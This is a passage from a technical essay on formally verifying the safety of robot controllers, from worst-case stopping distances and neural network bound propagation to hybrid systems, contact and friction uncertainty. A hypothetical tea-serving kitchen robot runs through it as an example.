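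Safety engineers also estimate how often the protective system will fail. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency stop design in which two monitored switches cut the power. The whole chain has an estimated 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 15,500 years of operation. This estimate doesn't prove that the stop will work, but no VLA model has a comparable figure. Google DeepMind warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

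However, the standard does not cover the tea robot. ISO (2025) excludes household products, places open to the public and hazards from an arm moving around on a mobile platform. All three exclusions apply to a mobile arm in a family kitchen. Engineers could still use the formulas, but they would have to justify the numbers again for children, narrow spaces and a moving base.

### The price of worst-case limits

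A robot that prepares for the worst case spends much of its time waiting. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, measured the effect in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, in which an arm moved objects near a person whose movements came from recordings. Their conventional baseline assumes that the person is always approaching at a constant speed. It computes the highest safe speed at distance S as

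v_max = √(v_h² + (bT)² + 2b(S − C)) − bT − v_h

where v_h is the person's speed, b the braking rate, T the reaction time and C the margin. This is the stopping calculation solved for the robot's speed. With the team's values (1.6 metres per second, 2.5 metres per second squared, 0.15 seconds and 0.25 metres), the arm may move at only 0.56 metres per second when the person is a metre away, and has to stop at 49 centimetres. It completed 41 laps.

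Parma and colleagues then replaced the rule with a control barrier function that uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the two will come while the robot brakes. With a simple version of this filter, the robot completed 994 laps but swerved so much that it reached only 63% of its intended waypoints. With a version that could also slow it down along its path, the robot completed 789 laps and reached 93%. Most of the lost productivity in this set-up therefore came from a crude rule rather than from safety itself. The loss can also be small to begin with. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a factory robot with learned skills recalculated a protective sphere around each of its links ten times a second, and production took 11% longer than with no safety stops.

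But the better filter relies on a prediction of the person's movement. In a test on a real arm, h was sometimes negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person's movement had changed faster than the estimate and the arm could not reverse at once. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin, which would lose some of the gain. The software also missed its two-millisecond deadline for finding a solution in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles per second, and repeated the previous command each time. Parma and colleagues conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but the guarantee can hold only for people who move as the model assumes.

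Separation also conflicts with the errand. Even at 0.25 metres per second, the robot must stay 40 centimetres from a person walking towards it, so it can't place a cup in Maria's hand. It could stop and let her reach for the cup, or switch to force limits for the last stretch and accept gentle contact.

### When stopping is dangerous

All these calculations end with the robot at rest, on the assumption that a robot at rest is harmless. Conventional machine safety relies on cutting the power, but a drone falls without power, and so does a two-legged robot, which needs power and a working balance controller to stand still. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. Braking harder isn't always safer either, because an abrupt halt can push the robot beyond what its controller can recover from. If the order to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish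 the step first.

The team built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid, with a light curtain across the open side. The delays added up to a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, in which a person walks 1.76 metres. Up to one second of that was the robot coming to a standstill. The team also cut the radio link twelve times, using four methods, and the robot came to a balanced stop within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds each time. This is encouraging, but twelve trials can't prove that the balance controller will always work, and the team does not claim certification for the whole system.

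Reachability theory can handle these cases. An engineer adds "fallen over" to the forbidden states and looks for commands that avoid both a fall and a collision, such as hovering, landing or completing the step. The mathematics stays the same, but the guarantee now depends on software and batteries working throughout the emergency, rather than on the motors being weak.

The tea robot has a milder version of the problem. Braking at 2 metres per second squared tilts the tea's surface by about 11 degrees. In a cup 8 centimetres wide, the tea rises 8 millimetres at the rim, and sloshing can take it higher. Halving the braking rate halves the tilt but increases the separation distance from 1.31 to 2.36 metres. The robot can avoid this trade-off by driving slowly whenever it carries something hot, provided it correctly identifies the cup as hot.

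Standards for balancing robots are still in preparation. ISO lists its standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft, the stage at which the responsible committee reviews the text. Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that China has a draft plan to develop humanoid robot standards by 2028, with safety among many other subjects.

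### Small forces with large effects

A robot can release far more energy than it supplies. Turning the knob on the gas hob takes about one joule of work, but if the burner doesn't light, a typical hob releases gas with about 2,500 joules of chemical energy every second. A robot can also pour a quarter of a litre of hot tea over someone's arm while staying well within any force limit. At 1 metre per second, the tea has only 0.125 joules of kinetic energy, but at 80°C it has to lose about 45,000 joules to cool to body temperature.

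A defender of premise 2 can reply that the proof left too much out of the state. If x includes the angle of the gas knob and the amount of gas in the room, engineers can forbid the combination of an open tap and no flame, and compute which commands lead to it. This works in principle, though it adds dimensions to the calculation. But someone has to think of each hazard before the calculation starts, including the gas, the bleach under the sink and the pan handle that sticks out over the floor.

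It is often easier to put the limit somewhere other than the motor. A mechanical stop can keep a fixed arm away from the hob, and a flame-failure valve shuts off the gas when the flame goes out, whether a person or the robot turned the knob. Like a weak motor, these measures work whatever the robot's model outputs. But each one deals with only one known hazard, and keeping the robot away from the hob also prevents it from cooking.

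Factories face the same difficulty and handle it outside the formulas. ISO 10218-2 does not cover explosive surroundings, the processing of materials such as food, or loads such as acids and molten metal. Engineers assess the risks of each installation, and Hartmann and colleagues count 22 kinds of task that the 2025 edition requires engineers to consider. They can do this because they know in advance what the robot will handle and where, whereas the owner of a robot that accepts any instruction may give it a task that no one anticipated, such as cleaning the oven.

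## Proving a neural network controller safe with known dynamics

Safety limits that hold for any output of the robot's model have to allow for outputs the model would never produce. A robot that reliably brakes for people could be allowed to drive faster than one that might do anything, but engineers must first analyse the network itself to prove that the robot will brake.

Premise 1, that motion follows known equations over a few state variables, helps most when the network is small, takes the exact state as input instead of camera images, and controls a machine with simple dynamics. To prove such a controller safe, engineers must bound the network's output for a whole set of states and track how the machine's state changes over time, since each output changes the next input.

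### Bounds on a network's output

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Bound propagation starts from a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, guaranteed limits on each neuron's output. One calculation covers all the inputs in those ranges.

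The best current verifiers use straight lines as limits, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett explain in *Closing the Loop* (2026). For every input x in the set, they find numbers W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ such that

W₁x + b₁ ≤ π(x) ≤ W₂x + b₂

where π(x) is the network's output. If the sum z entering a ReLU is always positive or always negative, the ReLU itself is a straight line over that range and the bounds lose nothing. If z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number r, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to enclose the bend between two lines:

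αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l)

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a correct lower line, so the verifier can tune α to make the final bounds tighter.

A network with two neurons shows the effect. Let u = −2 × ReLU(x) + 2 × ReLU(−x), which equals −2x for every x. If x lies between −0.25 and 0.25, both neurons are unstable, and with α = ½ the lines give −2x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −2x + 0.25. These bounds are correct but looser than necessary.

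Branch-and-bound removes the slack by dividing the problem into cases. When x is zero or positive, the first neuron passes it on, the second outputs zero, and the bounds shrink to exactly u = −2x. The negative half works the same way. A verifier keeps splitting cases whose bounds are too loose to decide the property, and drops a case once its bounds prove the property there. If it finds a counterexample, it returns that input. Graphics processors can work on many cases at once.

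In the worst case, every unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so 100 of them could produce about 10^30. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This is because even a small network can encode a hard logic puzzle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe test problems that do this in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). A puzzle with v true-or-false variables and c conditions becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons, which can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. Proving that the network never produces that output amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

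### Following the machine through time

Suppose x is the gripper's distance in metres from a target, and every 0.1 seconds a controller sets the velocity to u = −2x. After one step the distance is x' = x + 0.1u = 0.8x. If the gripper starts between 0.5 and 1 metre away, the range of possible distances is 0.5 metres wide and shrinks by a fifth at each step, to about 0.05 metres after ten steps.

Naive interval arithmetic widens the range instead. It computes the range of u as −2 to −1, then adds the ranges of x and 0.1u. The lowest sum is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the highest is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the range is now 0.6 metres wide. It widens because the calculation combines a gripper at 1 metre with a command that the controller issues only at half a metre. Each further step multiplies the width by 1.2, and after ten steps it is 3.1 metres. If there is a wall 20 centimetres behind the target, the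 calculation can't rule out a collision from the fourth step onwards, although the real gripper never reaches the target.

The repair is to keep u as an expression in x instead of replacing it with a range. For u = −2x, substitution gives x' = 0.8x and the exact answer. Real networks are not perfectly straight lines, but bound propagation supplies lines on either side. If it shows that u is always within 0.1 of −2x, then

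0.8x − 0.01 ≤ x' ≤ 0.8x + 0.01

and after t steps the accumulated error is at most 0.01 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^(t−1)). This sum never exceeds 0.05 metres, however long the robot runs, because the controller shrinks old errors along with the distance.

| Step | True range (m) | Naive intervals (m) | Linear bounds, u within 0.1 of −2x (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
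| 1 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.20 to 0.41 | −0.21 to 0.83 | 0.18 to 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.05 to 0.11 | −1.47 to 1.63 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

With several state variables, a similar problem arises between steps. Concrete reachability, as Akinwande and colleagues call it, draws a box around the possible states after each step and calculates the next step from the whole box. When the set of states rotates, as it does when a wheeled robot turns, the box includes many states the robot can't reach. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box with twice its area, and the next step is calculated from the empty corners too. Symbolic reachability avoids much of this error by bounding later states with linear functions of the starting state.

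The equations of motion need bounds too, since they usually contain curved terms such as speed × cos(heading). Some tools replace the motion over a short period with a polynomial plus a range that covers the error. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, describes sets of states with shapes that can tilt and bend. Shapes that fit better take longer to compute. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) let the user trade fit for speed when analyzing recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Their method can compute the reachable set exactly by using a yes-or-no variable for each unstable neuron, or run faster with a looser result by capping the number of these variables. But they also represent the machine's dynamics with a neural network, so the result applies to a real machine only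 as far as that network matches it.

### Twelve benchmarks for complete systems

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition, tests such methods on each machine together with its controller. The 2026 competition had four tools and twelve benchmarks, including a cruise control, a drone and a docking spacecraft. No benchmark has more than twelve state variables, and Sasaki and colleagues report that no controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The equations are known exactly, apart from a tiny disturbance in one benchmark and a pilot's choices in another, so the conditions are close to ideal for premise 1.

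One benchmark uses a four-rotor drone whose controller has about 9,300 parameters. The drone may start up to 40 centimetres from the origin along each axis, moving at up to 0.4 metres per second along each, and must settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within five seconds. CORA proves in 33 seconds that the drone does so from every such starting state.

The four tools differ a great deal, as these results show:

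| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s | Proved, 0.1 s |
| Drone | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown | No result |
| Navigation, normal training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved | No result |
| Navigation, robust training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s | Proved, 33 s |
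| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | Unknown | No result |

CROWN-Reach takes nearly an hour on the drone because it divides the starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach can prove the drone safe only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower in each dimension. No tool is best for every problem, so an engineer with a new controller can't easily predict whether a proof will succeed.

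Spacecraft docking is hard to verify even though it has only four state variables and linear equations. Simulated runs suggest that the controller is safe, but CORA's computed set of states "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety requirement, a speed limit that rises nonlinearly with distance from the other craft. The margin is also very thin. In the worst starting state, the craft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so a speed bound that is 2% too high is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeds when the starting velocities are halved.

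Frequent control is another obstacle. In the CartPole benchmark, a cart must balance a pole and bring it almost to rest. The controller acts 50 times a second, so the bounds can loosen 500 times over ten seconds. CORA could complete a proof only after every starting range was cut to 40% of its original size, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. π0.7 runs its large network only two or three times a second, so a proof would involve fewer passes through the network, but each would be vastly harder to analyze.

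The aircraft benchmark, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, shows that a safety proof can depend on how people respond. Nine small networks advise a pilot who is descending towards another aircraft about 130 feet below. The two aircraft must stay at least 100 feet apart vertically. If the pilot initially descends at 19.5 feet per second, the proof succeeds even when the pilot always picks the least helpful acceleration that the advice permits. At 22.5 feet per second, it succeeds for the middle permitted acceleration but not for the least helpful one. At 25.5 feet per second, the aircraft come too close with either acceleration.

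Small changes to the model of time can reverse a result too. Three of the tools prove that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates 20 times a second. The same controller violates the requirement in immrax, which models it as reacting continuously. It also fails in the version that Akinwande and colleagues tested, where the pendulum itself moves in discrete steps. A proof about a robot arm would likewise have to model the arm's delays correctly.

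The tools settled ten of the twelve benchmarks by proof or counterexample, though sometimes in simplified form. The benchmarks are the same as in 2025, and the tools can settle nearly the same ones. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum took 14 minutes instead of 40. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and richer dynamics in future editions.

### Better ways to search

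Two methods from 2026 are designed to limit the growth of errors over time. CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in September, treats the equations of motion as extra nodes in the network's computation. It encloses each curved term between linear bounds, so that bound propagation can run through the controller and the machine in turn over the whole period. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split an unstable neuron, as ordinary branch-and-bound does, or split the machine's state at an intermediate time. For a wheeled robot, it might separate the runs that pass to the left of some line at step 15 from those that pass to the right. With the same number of cases, such splits produced final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

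The team tested CLIPPER on a discrete-time version of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, where the requirements hold in eight of the twelve tasks. CLIPPER certified six of those eight and CORA five. Cruise control took CLIPPER half a second and CORA a minute, but a turning vehicle took CLIPPER 79 seconds and CORA 13, probably because CLIPPER still returns its sets as boxes. Spacecraft docking and the drone remained unsolved, although CORA proves the drone safe in continuous time. CLIPPER is a clear advance on earlier methods of its type, one of which took more than four hours for the turning vehicle, but it hasn't yet extended these proofs to a new class of machine.

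*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines reasoning forward from the starting states with reasoning backward from the outcome. To show that a vehicle avoids an obstacle for 50 steps, FABRIC computes the states the vehicle could be in after 47 steps and, separately, the states that could lead to a collision in the last three. The vehicle is safe if these sets don't overlap and it can't hit the obstacle in the first 47 steps. To show that the vehicle reaches a goal, FABRIC instead computes a set of states from which arrival is certain and checks that it contains every state possible after 47 steps. The collision set must be an over-approximation and the arrival set an under-approximation, since an error in the other direction would make the proof unsound.

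For the vehicle with the largest controller, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to prove both properties in one run. FABRIC took 409 seconds to prove that the vehicle avoids the obstacle and 385 to prove that it reaches the goal, a total of 794 seconds, which is about 3.7 times faster. On an easy benchmark, the backward analysis took more time than it saved, and on an aircraft model with six state variables it helped with avoidance but not with reaching the goal.

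### Networks checked on their own

In VNN-COMP, the competition that includes the logic puzzles, tools check networks outside the control loop. They don't have to track a machine over time, so they can handle much larger networks. The 2026 main track had 3,373 tasks, with subjects as varied as power grids, image generators and a small sentence classifier. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

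| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The older ACAS Xu tasks originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools can now settle all of them in less than two minutes each. AI is making such tools easier to build. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create Vibecheck in two months, and the tool finished second.

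But verifiers have bugs too. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on such proofs, so that people need to trust only a short proof checker.

The networks most like a VLA model are two vision transformers, which have the same basic architecture as large language models. They have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and sort 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes. The task is to prove that the answer stays the same when every colour value changes by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. To make this feasible, the designers reduced the number of layers and simplified part of the architecture. The two networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images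 correctly. π0.7, with about 5 billion parameters, is roughly 70,000 times larger, and each of its camera images contains 196 times as many numbers.

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks of similar size. Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two linear pieces. A transformer also multiplies uncertain quantities by each other, and no finite number of splits makes a product exactly linear. Multiplication also compounds errors, so if two positive numbers are each uncertain by 10%, their product can be up to 21% too high.

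The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which is 36 times smaller than π0.7. Verifying a VLA model would be harder than that difference in size suggests, because the set of inputs around each photograph in the VGGNet16 tasks can be tiny. Some tasks allow only one pixel to change. A proof for the tea robot would have to cover everything its cameras might see as people, cups and sunlight move around the kitchen.

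Work on language models has reached a similar size with weaker guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a certification method to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, to certify that its predicted next token stays the same under very small changes to its internal representation of the text. For changes of up to 0.002, the method succeeded in 40% of cases. It widens its bounds by a safety factor of two. The evidence that this factor is large enough comes from 450 sampled checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, none of which found an error. These checks are useful evidence, but a strict proof can't rest on a factor justified by sampling.

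### Why size alone does not decide

Tests of FABRIC suggest that size alone doesn't explain why VLA models are out of reach. Akinwande and colleagues trained each controller in three sizes, the largest with four times as many neurons as the smallest. For the aircraft model, forward analysis took 6,980 seconds with the smallest controller, 5,823 with the middle one and 7,223 with the largest, which is about 3% longer than with the smallest.

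The number of inputs often matters more than the number of parameters. The networks in one VNN-COMP group contain image generators and have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the best tools settled 20 of the group's 21 tasks. A verifier can divide five input ranges into small pieces, whereas cutting each of 3,072 ranges in half would produce 2^3,072 pieces.

Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, a program used to create another VNN-COMP benchmark, makes a network harder to verify by increasing the number of unstable neurons without changing the output for any input.

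Engineers can also train networks to be easy to verify. The two navigation controllers in ARCH-COMP each have two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 4,600 parameters. The first was trained in the ordinary way, on individual states. For the second, training passed whole sets of nearby states through the network and adjusted the weights for each set as a whole, which rewards behaviour that varies little within a set. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. It needs 33 seconds for the drone's controller, which has twice as many parameters as either.

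Such training lowers accuracy, at least for images. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained to withstand changes of either 2/255 or 8/255 to each colour value. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of tasks for the standard network at 2/255 and on 14.3% for a wider version. At 8/255 it ran out of time on only 1.3% for both widths, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from about 84% to 57%. A network can be easy to verify partly because it distinguishes less, but a kitchen robot needs to tell a cup from a bowl. Nothing in π0.7's training objective keeps the bounds narrow.

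Sometimes a different kind of proof avoids the long chain of steps. One VNN-COMP benchmark, cersyve, uses certificates that work like control barrier functions, so the verifier only has to check that no single step leads out of the safe set. This check covers the whole range of states, and the equations of motion are built into the network. Three tools settled all twelve tasks, proving six certificates correct and six wrong. The systems have two to six state variables.

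The network that drives the motors of Figure's humanoid might be the most plausible target for such a proof among current robots. Its 10 million parameters are well within the range of sizes in VNN-COMP. But the network updates 1,000 times a second, so a proof about five seconds of walking would have to cover 5,000 passes through it, compared with 50 for the ARCH-COMP drone. A certificate would reduce this to one step, though someone would first have to find a certificate for a machine with dozens of joints, whose feet keep making and breaking contact with the floor.

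## Contact, friction and people, where the physical model is uncertain

The machines in these proofs mostly fly, drive or swing freely, and fairly simple equations describe how they move. Most VLA models control robots that handle objects. When the tea robot grips a cup, sets it on the counter or lets Maria take it, the equations change at the moment of contact. They then also depend on quantities nobody has measured, such as how slippery the cup is. Premise 1, the claim about known equations, is weakest here.

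### Apart, sticking or sliding

Two surfaces that might touch are apart, sticking or sliding, and each case has its own equations. Surfaces that are apart exert no force on each other. If they stick, friction takes whatever value prevents movement, up to μN, where N is the force pressing them together and μ is the coefficient of friction. If they slide, friction equals μN and opposes the movement. With eight possible contacts, there are up to 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations at every step and up to about 10³⁸ sequences over ten steps.

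For rigid objects this count is too high. *Passive Static Equilibrium with Frictional Contacts and Application to Grasp Stability Analysis* (2018) considers a flat object whose contacts can stick or slip in either direction. The contacts cannot move independently, because three numbers describe the whole object's motion (two for sliding and one for turning). With eight contacts, at most 227 of the 3⁸ combinations are compatible with such a motion. Cheng, Huang and colleagues report in *Contact Mode Guided Motion Planning for Quasidynamic Dexterous Manipulation in 3D* (2021) that a rigid object in three dimensions usually has between 50 and 400 combinations, few enough for their planning program to list. But even 50 per step makes about 10¹⁷ sequences over ten steps, and the reduction doesn't apply to a sponge or a bag of flour, whose parts can move separately.

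Contact also makes tiny differences matter. A finger that passes a millimetre above the cup's rim does nothing, while one a millimetre lower knocks the cup over. A verifier has to split its set of possible positions at that boundary, much as it splits a ReLU neuron at zero. Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, make use of this similarity. A contact with gap g and force λ satisfies

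g ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, gλ = 0

because there is no force across a gap. The output y = ReLU(z) satisfies conditions of the same form: y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0. The team can therefore describe a ReLU controller and the contacts it causes in one system of conditions, and search for a single proof that the whole system is stable.

The equations in some friction models can have more than one solution, even in ordinary situations. *Lyapunov stability of a rigid body with two frictional contacts* (2016) notes that when a body rests on two sticking contacts, infinitely many pairs of contact forces are consistent with its staying still. A cup held between two fingers stays still whether each finger presses with 5 newtons or 50. To tell whether a paper cup is about to collapse, engineers need a force measurement or a model of how soft the cup is.

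### Switching between equations

Engineers describe such situations as hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes. In the definition that Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, use, slightly simplified here, a hybrid system has

- a finite list of modes q;
- for each mode, an equation ẋ = f_q(x, a, w) and a region of states in which it applies;
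- rules for switching between modes, each with a reset x⁺ = R(x) that gives the state just after the switch.

When the tea robot lowers a cup onto the counter at 0.1 metres per second, the system switches from "carrying" to "resting" and the cup's speed resets to zero. The robot chooses some switches, such as opening its gripper. Others happen because the state leaves the region where the current equation of motion applies, as when the cup touches the counter.

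In general, no algorithm can decide whether a hybrid system will ever reach a forbidden state. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues proved this in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998), even for a system of clocks with one added stopwatch, a clock that can pause. They showed that such a system can imitate a simple but fully general computer, so an algorithm that could always decide whether the system reaches a forbidden state could also decide whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible. *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (2013) cites a similar result for systems with only three variables, which change at constant rates within each region.

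An algorithm can always decide the question for some restricted classes of system, such as those whose variables are all clocks that never pause. Henzinger and colleagues extended this result to initialized rectangular automata, in which each variable changes at a rate between fixed limits, the system never compares two variables, and it resets a variable whenever that variable's rate limits change. They illustrate rate limits with a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. The tank would belong to the decidable class only if its level were reset each time the valve turned. A real water level doesn't jump to a new value when a valve turns, and neither does the position of a cup when a finger touches it.

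*On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that setting a time limit makes reachability decidable for rectangular automata whose variables never decrease, but not for those whose variables can both rise and fall, as an arm's joint angles do. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) shows that even the decidable case is NEXPTIME-complete, so the computation needed can grow exponentially with the size of the system.

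These theorems are about whole classes of systems, so a particular robot may still be verifiable. Engineers can over-approximate the reachable set for the next few seconds and accept that the answer will sometimes be "unknown". They can also design a robot to make a proof easier to find. For the tea robot, the amount of computation required and the missing measurements are bigger obstacles than undecidability.

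### How slippery is the cup?

To cover an unknown quantity such as friction, engineers can include a range of values in the disturbance set W, but choosing the range is difficult. Two fingers can hold a cup of mass m if friction supports its weight, 2μN ≥ mg, so each finger must press with at least

N = mg/2μ

Suppose engineers assume that a full cup weighs at most 0.5 kilograms and that μ is at least 0.3 (the figures are illustrative). The worst case requires a grip of 8.2 newtons, so they can prove that 10 newtons will hold the cup. But if the cup is wet and μ is only 0.1, friction can support only 2 newtons of the cup's 4.9-newton weight, and the cup falls. The proof is mathematically correct, but W was too small because it left out cups this slippery.

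The engineers could extend W to include μ = 0.1, which raises the required grip force to 24.5 newtons. If W also includes paper cups that collapse at 15 newtons, no single grip force works for every cup, so the proof fails. The robot might still handle both a wet mug and a dry paper cup if it could detect which one it was holding.

Measurements can help engineers choose the range. *Formal verification of robotic surgery tasks by reachability analysis* (Bresolin, 2015) models a surgical puncture as a hybrid system and studies how measurement error and controller settings affect its safety. *Formal Verification of Robotic Contact Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Tang and Althoff, 2023) argues that tests often fall short for contact tasks because they have uncountably many possible outcomes, and proposes computing reachable sets instead.

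In their later paper, *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) determine how large the model's uncertainty should be by requiring its reachable set to enclose every measurement recorded so far. They add uncertainty to both the motion within each mode and the switches between modes, then use optimisation to find the model's parameters together with the uncertainty needed to enclose the measurements. They demonstrate this on two robots with three degrees of freedom each, using linear equations within each mode.

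Setting limits from measurements is much better than guessing, but the next measurement may still fall outside them. Suppose engineers measure the friction of 99 cups, drawn at random from those the robot will handle, and use the lowest and highest values as their limits. The next cup has a 2% chance of falling outside those limits. Adding a margin reduces the risk but makes proof harder, because it has to cover a larger set of values. The measurements also have to come from conditions similar to those the robot will work in. Measurements of dry mugs in a laboratory are little help in predicting the friction of a greasy one in a family kitchen.

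### Walking robots, a bucket and a cube

Researchers have recently verified some systems that make and break contact, though they simplify the physics considerably.

*Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-legged walker with four state variables: the length and angle of the supporting leg and the rates at which they change. The method computes all the states the walker could be in after one step. If these lie inside the walker's set of starting states, the same holds after every later step, so calculating one step covers a walk of any length. The calculation took about 20 seconds. Earlier methods took 17.7 minutes and about 36 hours for a similar four-variable walker, although the team cautions that the methods are not directly comparable.

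In the model, the walker is a single mass on a telescoping leg, its foot neither slips nor bounces, and the floor is level. Madabushi and colleagues started 100 simulated walks on the edge of the verified set, and all stayed inside it for 15 steps. The simulations used the same model as the proof, so they check the calculation but give no evidence about walking on a real floor with a toy on it.

Borquez and colleagues extend Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to hybrid systems and test their method on a real four-legged robot. Their safety filter can correct a controller's choice of mode as well as its continuous commands. They prove that the filter keeps the system in the safe set whatever controller it is paired with. They also compute the states from which the robot is guaranteed to reach a goal without entering a forbidden state on the way. These guarantees hold only for disturbances within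 a bounded set W, which someone still has to choose.

Work on handling objects is the closest to what VLA models do. In *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes*, Li and Chou (2026) plan how robot arms should push a bucket and how a robot hand should turn a cube. Planning programs usually improve a plan by calculating how small changes in the commands affect the result. Before the robot touches the bucket, small changes have no effect on it, so the calculation gives no guidance. Many planners therefore use smoothed physics, in which the robot exerts a weak force on the bucket before touching it. A plan can then rely on this imaginary force and fail with a real bucket.

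Li and Chou put limits on the error. They write the next state as

x⁺ = f_κ(x, a) + E_κ(x, a)w

where f_κ is the smoothed prediction, E_κ is the size of the correction due to each contact, and every entry of w lies between 1 and 2. They then compute a tube around the planned path and choose a feedback controller that keeps the tube away from forbidden states. In 1,000 simulated bucket tasks, none of their runs broke a constraint. With an earlier planner, 3.1% did, because the arms collided or the bucket fell off the table.

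| System | Size | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Madabushi and colleagues | 4 state variables | Level floor, no slipping or bouncing | Stays in the verified set for any number of steps |
| Two robots in contact tasks, Tang and Althoff | 3 degrees of freedom each | Linear equations in each mode | Model encloses the recorded behaviour |
| Bucket pushed by two arms, Li and Chou | 9 degrees of freedom | Slow movement, known mass, friction and shape | No violations in 1,000 simulated runs |
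| Cube turned in a robot hand, Li and Chou | 22 degrees of freedom | Slow movement, known mass, friction and shape | Cube turned 90 degrees, path stayed inside the tube |

The method handles twenty-two degrees of freedom, far more than the roughly five dimensions a grid can handle, partly because it covers much less than a grid does. Each tube surrounds one plan from one known starting position. The plan for the cube lasts a second but takes about ten minutes to compute. The method also assumes that movement is slow enough to ignore momentum, so it could not cover tea sloshing in a cup.

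The certificate has gaps even within the model. The error formula assumes that a force at one contact doesn't affect the others. This isn't strictly true in the examples, so Li and Chou rely on a numerical check that the formula still holds when the interaction is weak enough. They also leave out the error from approximating nonlinear equations with linear ones, but say that widening the tubes could account for it.

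### Predicted and recorded motion

Li and Chou also tried the bucket task on two real arms, so the predicted motion can be compared with the actual motion. The bucket reached its goal with a small error, even though the model's values for mass and joint stiffness were not exact. Its recorded path stayed "largely within the computed tubes", apart from noise in the position estimates.

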